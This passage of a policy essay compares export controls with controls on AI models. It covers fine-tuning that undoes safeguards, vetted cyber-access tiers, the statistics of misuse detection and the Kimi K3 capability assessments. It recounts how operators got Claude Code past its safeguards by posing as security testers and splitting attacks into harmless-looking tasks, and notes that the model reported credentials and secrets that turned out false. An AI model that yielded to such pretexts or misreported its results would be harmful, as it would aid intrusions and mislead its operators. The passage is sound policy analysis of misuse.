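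But a model can match an unfiltered model's predictions without recovering all of its skill. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models to eight times that share of the original training, the protected models were still worse at medical questions than the ones that had only been filtered.

The 2 million tokens that defeated this defence can't be compared with the 300 million that the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. *Deep Ignorance* used larger models and tested whether they could answer questions on a narrow subject. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted ordinary medical writing, an ability that probably recovers much sooner. A rating such as "resists 300 million tokens" therefore means little unless it also names the test and the score that counts as success. Casper and colleagues add that some researchers count tokens, while others count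 training steps, computing power or effort, which makes defences hard to compare.

All of these attacks use far less computation than the limit on further training in entry 4E091. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, roughly one two-millionth of what the entry would have let anyone add to an open-weight model. Even $1 million of H100 time, at the assumed $3 an hour, buys only about a twentieth of that limit.

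### What a failed attack proves

Testing can put an upper bound on a model's adaptation cost, but it cannot show that the cost is high. If testers restore a missing ability for $5,000, that cost is at most $5,000. If they spend $5,000 and fail, they have shown only that their own methods don't work at that price, and somebody with a better method might succeed for $500.

A failed attempt to make a model harmful is still some evidence that doing so is hard, and the evidence is stronger if the testers were skilled, well funded and tried many different methods. The gpt-oss test is more reassuring than a graduate student's weekend attempt would be. But interpreting it still requires judging how likely the testers were to find the best method, and nobody has a good way to quantify that.

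The missile regime's payload and range rule rests on known physics, and evaluators of AI models have no equivalent. The experiments with medical text offer the beginnings of a formula, since they measure how much further training it takes to overcome a defence in models of different sizes. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less further training in proportion to their original training, whether the defence is filtering or later suppression. Glarou and Jaggi's figures show a similar trend. Their defence failed after further training equal to about 0.017 percent of the original training tokens for the smallest model and 0.010 percent for the largest, although the absolute number of tokens rose. But the largest model in either study had under 2 billion weights, and gpt-oss has about 120 billion. Extending the trend that far, or from medicine to nerve agents, would require further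 tests.

Skill is the least understood requirement. Experts carried out all of these attacks, so the results show how much computing and data an expert needs, but not whether a beginner would succeed or how long it would take. An evaluator could find out by giving people with different levels of experience the same budget and a harmless stand-in task, and recording how far each person gets.

An upper bound on the work required can also fall after the test, because somebody may publish a better method, share a data set or upload a copy that has already been modified. The provider of a hosted model can respond to problems found after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't replace the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have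 already downloaded. Casper and colleagues reported more than 3 million downloads of that model a month.

By releasing a model in stages, a developer can learn more about how easily it can be turned to harm before publishing the weights. The developer could at first keep the weights on its own servers and let a limited group train the model further there. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer would usually not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse while it can still change its plans. If someone in the group restores a dangerous ability in an afternoon, the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

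## What can the provider of a hosted model know about its users' purposes?

An exporter usually knows who the buyer is but sees little of what happens after delivery. The provider of a hosted model may know only a customer's email address and payment card, but it receives every request the customer makes and can refuse the next one. It also has far more customers. A provider with 100 million users cannot telephone each of them, as a sales team can with everyone who orders a five-axis milling machine.

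Providers have ended up with rough counterparts of the main export control procedures. Identity checks correspond to customer screening, misuse detectors to red flags, a user's explanation of a task to an end-use statement, and a vetted access programme to a licence. The main difference is that a company runs the whole process. Reddie observes that controlling how people use AI makes firms gatekeepers who must judge intent, although their commercial incentives may not match the public interest.

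### Private licences

OpenAI began offering security professionals vetted access to its models in February 2026, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Anthropic was stricter at first. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April only about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was opening its tools to a wider group of verified users. Both companies now sort applicants into tiers.

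Anyone can ask Anthropic's generally available models to review code or repair known flaws. People whose security work the safeguards block can apply for one of the three tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
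- Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and the writing of attack code. It is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each, and the target for a decision is two weeks.
- Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Each organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

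An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must also provide evidence such as an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The 2021 American rule on intrusion tools also relies on the owner's permission.

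An export official would also recognise Anthropic's reasons for turning applicants away. Anthropic considers what the organisation does, whether its identity can be confirmed, whether access might be diverted, and whether a government might compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The American military clauses depend on the country, but Anthropic doesn't name any countries when it states this caution.

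Approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission. Under the most common arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model, and clients receive the finished work without seeing the raw output. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The Ninth Circuit panel objected to similarly broad discretion in the encryption rules, but the First Amendment doesn't bind a private company.

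OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, is open to adults and organisations, while Daybreak Red, for advanced security testing, is generally open only to organisations. The verification company Persona runs a "Know Your Business" check on each organisation, and OpenAI then reviews its suitability, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Access to the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval, and by default its API accepts requests only from internet addresses registered in advance.

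The Blue and Red tiers give very different amounts of help. It-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that, in one test, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol model answered 1.5 percent of the security requests and the Daybreak Blue version about 2 percent. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only approved Red customers can use, answered 57.3 percent. On these figures, an attacker would gain a great deal by deceiving the reviewers for Red but little by deceiving those for Blue, so it makes sense to concentrate the checking on Red.

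OpenAI asks applicants on its form how they plan to use the access, and their answers, which OpenAI calls "intake responses and attestations", become part of the contract. These answers are the closest thing to an end-use statement in either programme. In the Japanese version of the form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, OpenAI writes that it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

Similar arrangements exist for biology, where organisations that apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* must describe themselves and their proposed uses. Anthropic's security tiers leave its biology safeguards in place, so a user permitted to attack a test network still can't get the answers about viruses that those safeguards block.

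### A false end-use statement

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

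Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It typically spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an attack. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. Some passwords Claude reported obtaining didn't work, and some information it presented as secret was public, so the operators had to check its findings.

The operators got past Claude's training by lying about the end use, saying they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software then split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server or trying a password, that looked legitimate on their own.

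Khan's middlemen had used the same method when they spread the orders for Libya's centrifuge plant across several suppliers. Each supplier could see only its own order, whereas Anthropic had all the requests sent to Claude in its records, though a person or an automated system still had to connect them.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the group because the activity was sustained. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Volume alone can't have been conclusive, and Anthropic doesn't describe the signal in detail. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims where appropriate. These steps could not undo the intrusions that had already succeeded, and Anthropic could observe only what the group did with Claude.

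A check on the stated purpose might have exposed the group sooner. A firm hired to test 30 organisations should have 30 contracts, and a reviewer could have asked to see one. Today the group would have to pass such a check to get Red Team Access, or else use a model with stronger safeguards. A state could probably set up a company with a registration number, a website and staff with real certifications, but this would take months and give reviewers a name to connect with whatever the company did.

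Good credentials don't always indicate good intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he or she had also broken into and extorted. A record of such rewards shows that a person can find flaws and has reported some of them, but not what the person does with the others.

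A user's requests sometimes reveal more about their purpose than their identity does. The same report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents watched for security products that recognised its malware, then rewrote the malware until those products no longer recognised it. A professional security tester might want this once, for an agreed exercise, but it is hard to think of a legitimate reason to keep doing it while the malware is running on foreign ministries' computers.

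OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model that the company trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should make the model less likely to go beyond its task and access another company's server. It would have done less to stop the operators of 2025, who would have set a false scope.

### When the account holder isn't the user

An approved customer's access to a hosted model can end up with someone else, as diverted goods do, and the customer may not know. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It explained that attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

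Resellers open or steal accounts and sell access to people the provider would have refused. The provider may see only one customer with a valid card and a confusing mixture of interests, and identity checks identify only the reseller. Both Anthropic and OpenAI forbid vetted customers to pass on their access without permission, but such a rule binds only the people who signed it, as with the distributors who sold chips on to Russia.

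Someone who steals access to a model does not have to sign anything. In the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, criminals stole API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, from companies they had broken into. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic now requires vetted customers to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a thief would have to steal at least two more keys to keep access for that long. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

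Distillation, another kind of diversion, takes the model's abilities instead of the account. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accuses of copying its models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its accusation isn't neutral evidence.

The questions used for distillation can all be harmless. Suppose a laboratory wants a million worked solutions to programming problems and spreads the questions over 1,000 accounts for ten days. Each account sends 100 questions a day, about as many as a keen programmer might. No single question or account shows the purpose, so the provider has to look for what the accounts have in common, such as payment details, timing or a suspiciously even coverage of topics.

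Copying a model through its answers matters for misuse because the rival's model runs without the original provider's filters and logs. If the rival publishes the weights, nobody can refuse later requests. The copy may be weaker than the original, but it could still be good enough for a particular attack.

### Ten thousand flags

Even an accurate misuse detector raises mostly false alarms, because very few accounts are malicious. Suppose 100 of a provider's one million accounts are malicious. A detector that catches 95 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag 95 malicious accounts and 9,999 legitimate ones.

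The detector flags 95 malicious accounts and 1 percent of the 999,900 innocent ones, which is 9,999 accounts. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,094 flags is correct. A provider that banned every flagged account would ban about 105 innocent customers for each malicious one.

Now suppose a person reviews every flag, recognises 90 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly condemns 1 percent of the innocent ones. About 86 malicious accounts and 100 innocent ones stay flagged, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct. But 14 malicious accounts now escape, up from five. At 15 minutes per account, the reviews would take one person more than a year.

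This calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's. The innocent accounts that a detector flags will often belong to security testers, whose work also looks like an attack to a person. If the reviewer wrongly condemned 20 percent of these innocent accounts, 2,000 would remain and only about one decision in 24 would be right. The reviewer therefore needs information beyond the requests themselves, such as the system owner's written permission or whether the addresses under test belong to the customer.

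Vetted access can supply some of this information in advance. If 6,000 of the 9,999 innocent accounts belonged to professionals who had already proved their identity and occupation, the provider could set those flags aside or treat them more leniently. The share of correct flags among the rest would still be low, rising from about 0.9 to 2.3 percent, but reviewers would have less than half as much to read.

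Providers combine automated checks with human review. Anthropic used automated safeguards and staff investigations to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The figure doesn't show how many malicious accounts escaped detection or how many innocent users had to explain themselves. Anthropic's vetted access programme also requires human review of automated flags by default, and the company limits the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't yet support that review.

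Like an exporter who sees a red flag, a provider that flags a customer can ask for an explanation before banning them, or block one kind of request while it waits for an answer. Innocent customers flagged by mistake then face a short delay but keep their accounts.

### Do logs amount to knowledge?

The knowledge standard may apply to an American provider even if ordinary use of a hosted model is not an export, because section 744.6 also restricts services that support certain weapons or military intelligence work. A provider with complete records of what its customers ask might seem to know their purposes.

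A provider that holds logs of a customer's requests probably doesn't, in the legal sense, know the customer's purpose if no employee has read them. The legal test requires awareness that a harmful purpose is highly probable. A single automated flag wouldn't meet that test either if fewer than one in a hundred such flags is correct. But if a reviewer reads the requests and concludes that the customer is probably designing a missile, the provider may know the purpose, because what one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge.

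This gives a provider some reason not to review flagged use. If it reviews 10,000 flags, it may acquire knowledge about a few dozen customers and a legal duty to stop serving them. A competitor that reviews none doesn't acquire that knowledge and saves the reviewers' salaries.

The ban on self-blinding is meant to remove this advantage, but it is better at stopping providers from giving up monitoring than at making them start. It works against a provider that switches off a detector or tells its staff not to open the alerts. But a provider that never built a detector because detectors are expensive has arguably not blinded itself, and it will see few red flags that would oblige it to ask questions.

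A rule written for providers could close the gap by requiring reasonable monitoring for the most dangerous capabilities. The due diligence test in the European clause on cyber-surveillance items comes closer to this. The rule should also protect a provider that investigates promptly and acts on what it finds, or companies will investigate only as much as the law requires. Reddie leaves open how much diligence to require, and no export rule yet sets a standard for AI.

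### The privacy objection

Monitoring users' purposes requires a provider to keep and sometimes read what people write to its models, which can include medical worries, legal problems and unpublished source code. Security researchers have a particular reason to object, because their requests may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. That would make the provider's logs valuable to intruders, and a government could also demand them. A dissident who needs help with an encrypted website may be safer without an account than with one that requires a passport.

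Providers can reply that monitoring also protects people's privacy. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes surveillance systems that customers had built to identify and monitor dissidents. The dissidents weren't Anthropic's customers and had no way to object. The company could hardly have found the systems without examining how people were using its models.

Providers can also limit what they keep. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* acknowledges that even its short 30-day limit on keeping Fable 5 data causes real difficulties with customers. Thirty days of data would have covered all three weeks in the stolen-key case. A patient attacker who worked for a few hours each month would leave much less to find.

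Some customers insist that a provider keep none of their data. OpenAI generally requires vetted API projects with zero retention to use a separate system called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. For now, organisations that already have an exemption can use its security tiers for internal work with no retention. Anthropic trusts these customers, but if someone stole one of their accounts, investigators would have less of a record to examine.

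The objection is strongest against identifying every user and keeping every conversation, since almost all of that data would concern innocent people. It is much weaker against setting conditions for a few thousand organisations that have asked for fewer safeguards, because they receive something in return and can still use the ordinary models if they dislike the terms.

### Training a model that stays on the provider's servers

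Some providers let customers train a hosted model further through an API. The customer uploads examples, the provider adjusts a private copy of the weights, and the customer sends requests to that copy without receiving it. This falls between the two forms of release, because the customer can change the model's behaviour as the owner of an open-weight model can, but only on the provider's computers.

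The training examples that a customer uploads are unusually good evidence of purpose. A customer can easily lie on an application form, but false training data would produce a model that doesn't do what the customer wants. If a company says it wants a better assistant for its accountants but uploads 5,000 examples of attacks on industrial controllers, a reviewer can infer its purpose from the examples.

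A careful attacker would hide harmful examples among ordinary ones. Suppose 2 percent of a set of 10,000 examples are harmful. A reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 36 percent chance (0.98^50) of seeing no harmful ones. If the reviewer reads 200, the chance falls to less than 2 percent. A program can check all 10,000, though it may miss examples that look harmful only in combination.

Hossain and colleagues found that training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals, so the provider has to test the finished copy as well as checking the training data. It could send the same few hundred harmful requests to the model before and after training. If the original refused 98 percent of them and the copy refuses 60 percent, the provider can withhold the copy, whatever the customer intended. It can also keep its separate filters running.

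These tests are more informative than the ones a developer can run before publishing weights, because the provider can examine the adaptation a particular customer has made, while the developer has to guess what strangers will do to the model. But the tests have to cover the right capabilities. A copy that still refuses to discuss nerve agents may have become much better at breaking into factory systems, and if the customer's data came from real factories, the provider may have no comparable system on which to test this.

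## Does a control make sense if the same capability is available elsewhere?

If one provider turns a customer away, the customer may be able to get a similar model from another provider or download one. Export officials call this problem foreign availability, meaning that buyers can get a comparable item from sources the control doesn't cover. In that case the control costs the exporter a sale and denies the buyer very little.

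### What the law asks for

The US rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 768*, set four criteria for the alternative. It must come from a non-US source. The country in question must be able to make or import it. There must be enough of it to defeat the purpose of the control, which for a country such as China means enough to meet its military needs. It must also be of comparable quality, which means that it fits the control list's description of the American item and resembles that item in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the reason for the control.

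An exporter who thinks a control is pointless can submit evidence such as catalogues, photographs and eyewitness statements. BIS assesses the evidence with the Defense and State Departments, and the Secretary of Commerce decides, normally within four months. If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the government must lift the national security control or approve the licence, unless it has a foreign policy reason to refuse or the President overrides the finding. A President who overrides it must negotiate with the foreign governments concerned to end the alternative supply.

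Exporters seem to use the procedure very little. In a paperwork notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected two respondents, who would spend an average of 255 hours each. The rules are also out of date, still listing Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now American allies, among the "controlled countries".

An open-weight model would easily meet some of these criteria, including quantity, because one published copy can supply everyone. Any dispute would be mostly about quality. But the first criterion would exclude a free American model, even though a foreign army can download it as easily as a Chinese one. Entry 4E091 avoided this problem by comparing closed models with the best open-weight model from any country. Anthropic's argument in June that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5 would have done badly under the standard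 criteria, because the model it named, GPT-5.5, is also American.

Under export control rules, officials ordinarily don't count an item as available to a friendly country if that country can get it only under a licence from another government that cooperates in the controls. By the same reasoning, a rival's hosted model behind identity checks and filters should count much less as an available alternative than a model anyone can download for free.

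### The Stanford computer studies

The fullest precedent for a general-purpose technology concerns computers. In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments wanted to know how fast a computer had to be before its export should need a licence, and commissioned a study from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that such a control rests on three premises:

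- Some problems of great importance to national security can't be solved, or can be solved only badly, without very fast computers.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems.
- Fast computers have features that make it possible to control them.

Without the first two premises there is no reason for a control, and without the third there is no way to make one work.

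Goodman and colleagues turned these premises into a test for any proposed threshold. They measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). For each dangerous application, such as designing a stealth aircraft, they asked people who did the work what was the least powerful computer they could usefully do it on. They also estimated the speed of the most powerful computer whose spread nobody could realistically stop, based on its size, the number sold, the variety of sellers and how easily owners could upgrade it. If a country of concern already had a faster computer, they would use that computer's speed instead.

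A workable threshold T must satisfy U ≤ T ≤ A, where U is the uncontrollable speed and A is the speed an application needs. If T is below U, officials are trying to control machines that anyone can get. If T is above A, exporters can freely sell machines fast enough for the application. If A is below U, no threshold can protect that application.

The study's figures show how quickly the range was moving:

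- In mid-1995, U was 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One group of research and development applications started at about 7,000, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 could therefore protect both groups.
- By late 1996 or 1997, the researchers expected U to reach about 7,500. The least demanding applications in the first group would then be beyond protection, but a threshold between 7,500 and 10,000 could still protect the second.
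- Before 2000, they expected U to exceed 16,000. A control could then protect only applications that needed even more computing power. For example, processing the signals from a planned type of towed sonar array would take at least 120,000 Mtops.

The gap was also closing because the speed needed for a given application tended to fall as programmers found better methods, much as the compute needed to train a given AI model does now.

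The Clinton administration's rules of January 1996 combined these figures with an end-user test. For countries such as Russia and China, an exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 Mtops to a civilian buyer, or above 2,000 Mtops to a military one. The exporter had to tell the two kinds of buyer apart. Before long, 17 American computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

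### Was the uncontrollable level real?

The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the study in *Export Controls* (1998) and had two main objections.

The first criticism was that Goodman and colleagues asserted, but did not show, that computers were uncontrollable. They never calculated what it would cost to keep computers from reaching countries of concern, and their criteria were vague. For instance, they put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand.

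The second was that they had looked only at how the United States used fast computers. They had also been asked what countries of concern could do with them, which is the subject of the second premise. The study's principal author replied that the US government didn't systematically collect the necessary data, and the study had recommended that it start. The reply explains why the question was left out but doesn't answer it, and the government relaxed the controls without waiting for the data.

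GAO also analyzed foreign availability itself and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the study's. It found that computers above 2,000 Mtops were not readily available to China, India or Russia from foreign sources without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad and had to obey US rules. The other suppliers, Japan, Germany and Britain, had similar controls. GAO believed that China's and India's own machines ran at roughly 2,000 to 2,500 Mtops, and an Energy Department official said Russia had never built one faster than 2,000.

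The Commerce Department answered that GAO was asking the wrong question. William Reinsch, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told senators that foreign availability "makes little sense" when American companies themselves sell thousands of machines around the world (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). By his count, companies had sold thousands of computers rated from 1,000 to 5,000 Mtops, a few thousand from 5,000 to 10,000, and only hundreds above that. Buyers could order some second-hand machines over the internet.

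Both sides could be right, because foreign production and loss of control are different. Reinsch's question is more useful for goods sold in bulk, since a weapons laboratory doesn't care where its computer was built. But his answer also suited the sellers. Whether a product is "uncontrollable" depends partly on how much a government is willing to spend to control it, and GAO was right that somebody should have estimated this.

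GAO also described a June 1998 Energy Department study that complicates the other half of the test. The study found that India and Pakistan might be able to make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops because their nuclear tests that May had given them data to work with. This suggests that the speed an application needs depends on what else the user has. Similarly, the difficulty of adapting a model to harm depends on the attacker's data and skill.

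In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that controls on computers were still viable but much weaker than before, and that it was becoming hard to find applications that clearly met all three premises.

Later growth in computer speed settled most of the argument. In a press release reproduced in *HPC Report* (Young, 1998), the Commerce Department noted that computers above 2,000 Mtops had become widely available by 1997, as the 1995 study predicted. That confirms only the study's easiest prediction, but the rest of the gap closed soon afterwards. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops. An ordinary office computer could therefore be as fast as those the 1996 rules had kept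 from Russian and Chinese buyers.

The government kept raising the limit to stay ahead of widely available computers. In 1992 an exporter needed a licence for computers above 195 Mtops, and by 2002 the limit for countries such as China was 190,000, nearly a thousand times as high. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls because there was no longer a meaningful standard for them, but a statute required him to keep them.

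But the gap can reopen. Goodman and colleagues expected new applications that would need more computing power than anyone could easily get. Training large AI models is one such application, so the United States can again control computing hardware, this time data-centre chips.

### Applying the test to Kimi K3

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a control can't take away the hacking skill that the best open-weight model already provides. A control on a more capable model makes sense if a particular attack requires more skill than that open model can supply.

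The best public evidence on these levels in mid-2026 is a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. AISI and CAISI published their results a week later, and CAISI (2026) updated them in August. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

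The institutes used two main tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and records how far it gets in turning each one into an attack. The stages range from early ones, such as making the program crash, to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

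| Test | GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Flaws taken to full code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The two tests lead to different conclusions about control. Kimi K3, the open model, never achieved full code execution, so it still seems unable to carry out an attack that requires this against a modern browser. Restricting the closed models that can do so would deny an attacker a capability that Kimi K3 does not seem to offer.

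Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack. If its true success rate is 10 percent, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The 10 percent estimate is very uncertain, though, and the true rate could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas repeated failures on a real network might get an attacker noticed. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. For that task, controls on closed models can at best make attacks less reliable.

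The institutes measured the US closed models' full ability by switching off the safeguards that operate outside the model itself. The public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The table therefore shows the models' abilities, not how much help a member of the public could get from them. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards might get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

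The institutes also ran only a limited set of tests, so the results are a lower bound on what Kimi K3 can do.

### How long does the gap last?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. It was written before AISI had tested Kimi K3 in the same way. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. That estimate covers general capability and includes closed models, but the delay is similar.

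If the shorter lag continued, open models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, would arrive between August and November. AISI warns against assuming this, because those two models were some of the largest jumps it has measured. Kimi K3 came out three months after them and had clearly not caught up.

A delay of a few months would achieve little for a machine tool, but it may be worthwhile for a model that finds software flaws, because defenders can use the time to fix them. Mozilla has already used Mythos Preview to fix flaws in bulk, and an attacker who gets an equally good model half a year later can't use those flaws against anyone who has installed the fixes. This benefit depends on defenders getting the model first, so a control that also shuts them out, as the June order did to many foreign users, wastes part of the delay it creates.

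### Added risk or sensitive capability?

In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer describes two ways for a government to decide which models to control. Under the incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether a model materially adds to what an adversary can already do. Under the capability-based approach, a sensitive capability is enough to justify a control, even if the same capability is available elsewhere. Anthropic made an incremental-risk argument when it defended Fable 5 in June.

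*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) took the first approach in the debate on open-weight models. It proposed judging these models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that from existing technology such as search engines and closed models. Under this proposal, an analyst would name a specific threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and only then ask what the open model adds. The paper found that much of the research on misuse had skipped these steps. For example, a study might report that a model explained how to make a pathogen without checking whether a web search would have turned up the same information.

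The best argument for the incremental approach is that a control is useful only if it denies somebody something. If five comparable models are free to download, restricting a sixth inconveniences its lawful users, while an attacker can still use the other five. Goodman and colleagues added that trying to control what can't be controlled damages the credibility of the controls that do work. The approach also keeps controls rare. Nearly every capable model can do something that an official might call sensitive, so without a comparison to what is already available, there is no obvious place to stop.

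There is also a strong argument for the capability-based approach, which is that publication can't be undone. Hoefer points out that a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may get it too late. Holding back a harmless model for six months delays its users by that long, while the loss from allowing the release of a dangerous one is permanent.

Comparing each model only with the best one already available also lets small increases in harmful capability add up. Suppose the best open-weight model completes some harmful task 10 percent of the time, and officials allow any release that adds less than 6 percentage points to the best available model. If ten successive releases each add 5 points, all of them pass. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but anyone can now download a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time.

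Kimi K3 shows how this could happen. It completed the simulated network attack, and the only earlier models the institutes mention as having done so are closed. Yet a reviewer might call its ExploitBench score a modest step, because it was only 8 points above GLM-5.2's.

The old foreign availability rules guard against a version of this problem by requiring each decision to take some account of the combined effect of approvals. An exporter whose licence application fails can argue that the buyer has other sources, and may win approval for that one sale. But the Bureau of Industry and Security will not let a series of such approvals end the control, and the Secretary must refuse any sale that would by itself make the control ineffective.

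Officials could do something similar for AI by comparing a new model both with what people could do at a fixed date and with the best model available now. The first comparison would show whether the danger had grown, and the second would show whether restricting this model could still reduce it. If the danger has grown but a restriction would not reduce it because the capability is already available elsewhere, the sensible response may be to spend money on defence.

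The Stanford test combines Hoefer's two approaches in much the same way. The level that a dangerous application needs concerns capability, and the uncontrollable level depends on what is available elsewhere. A government that considered only capability would try to control office computers. If it considered only availability, it could end up controlling machines that no dangerous application needed.

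Hoefer doubts that agencies have the technical capacity to judge incremental risk, which requires up-to-date knowledge of models worldwide. He expects them to drift towards the capability-based approach because it is easier to administer. The Kimi K3 assessment partly addresses his doubt about capacity, since two governments compared a new model with its rivals within a week of its release. But it covered only hacking, and no published rule connected the result to any decision.

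### When users can go elsewhere

American companies already treat Chinese open-weight models as substitutes for American ones. In April 2026 two House committee chairmen opened an investigation into Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In July they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash about its use of Chinese AI, and acknowledged that companies may choose these models for their competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

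The chairmen treat this as a risk to national security and cybersecurity. According to the House Select Committee on China, their investigation covers models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, including ones that companies access through an API. The April announcement also warned that Airbnb's and Anysphere's decisions to build products on Chinese models threaten critical infrastructure.

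Price is part of the attraction. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The ratio was far larger between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, and other kinds of work may give different ratios.

Critics argue that controls on American models will push users towards models that nobody controls. The computer industry made a similar argument in the 1990s, when it warned that limits on American machines would send buyers to foreign competitors. Controls on AI have a further drawback, because a user who switches from a hosted model to a downloaded one also leaves behind the hosted model's filters and monitoring.

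The companies in the House investigation were free to use American models and chose Chinese ones for ordinary commercial reasons, so they aren't evidence that restrictions cause users to switch. But their choice shows that many users could switch easily if a restriction gave them a reason to.

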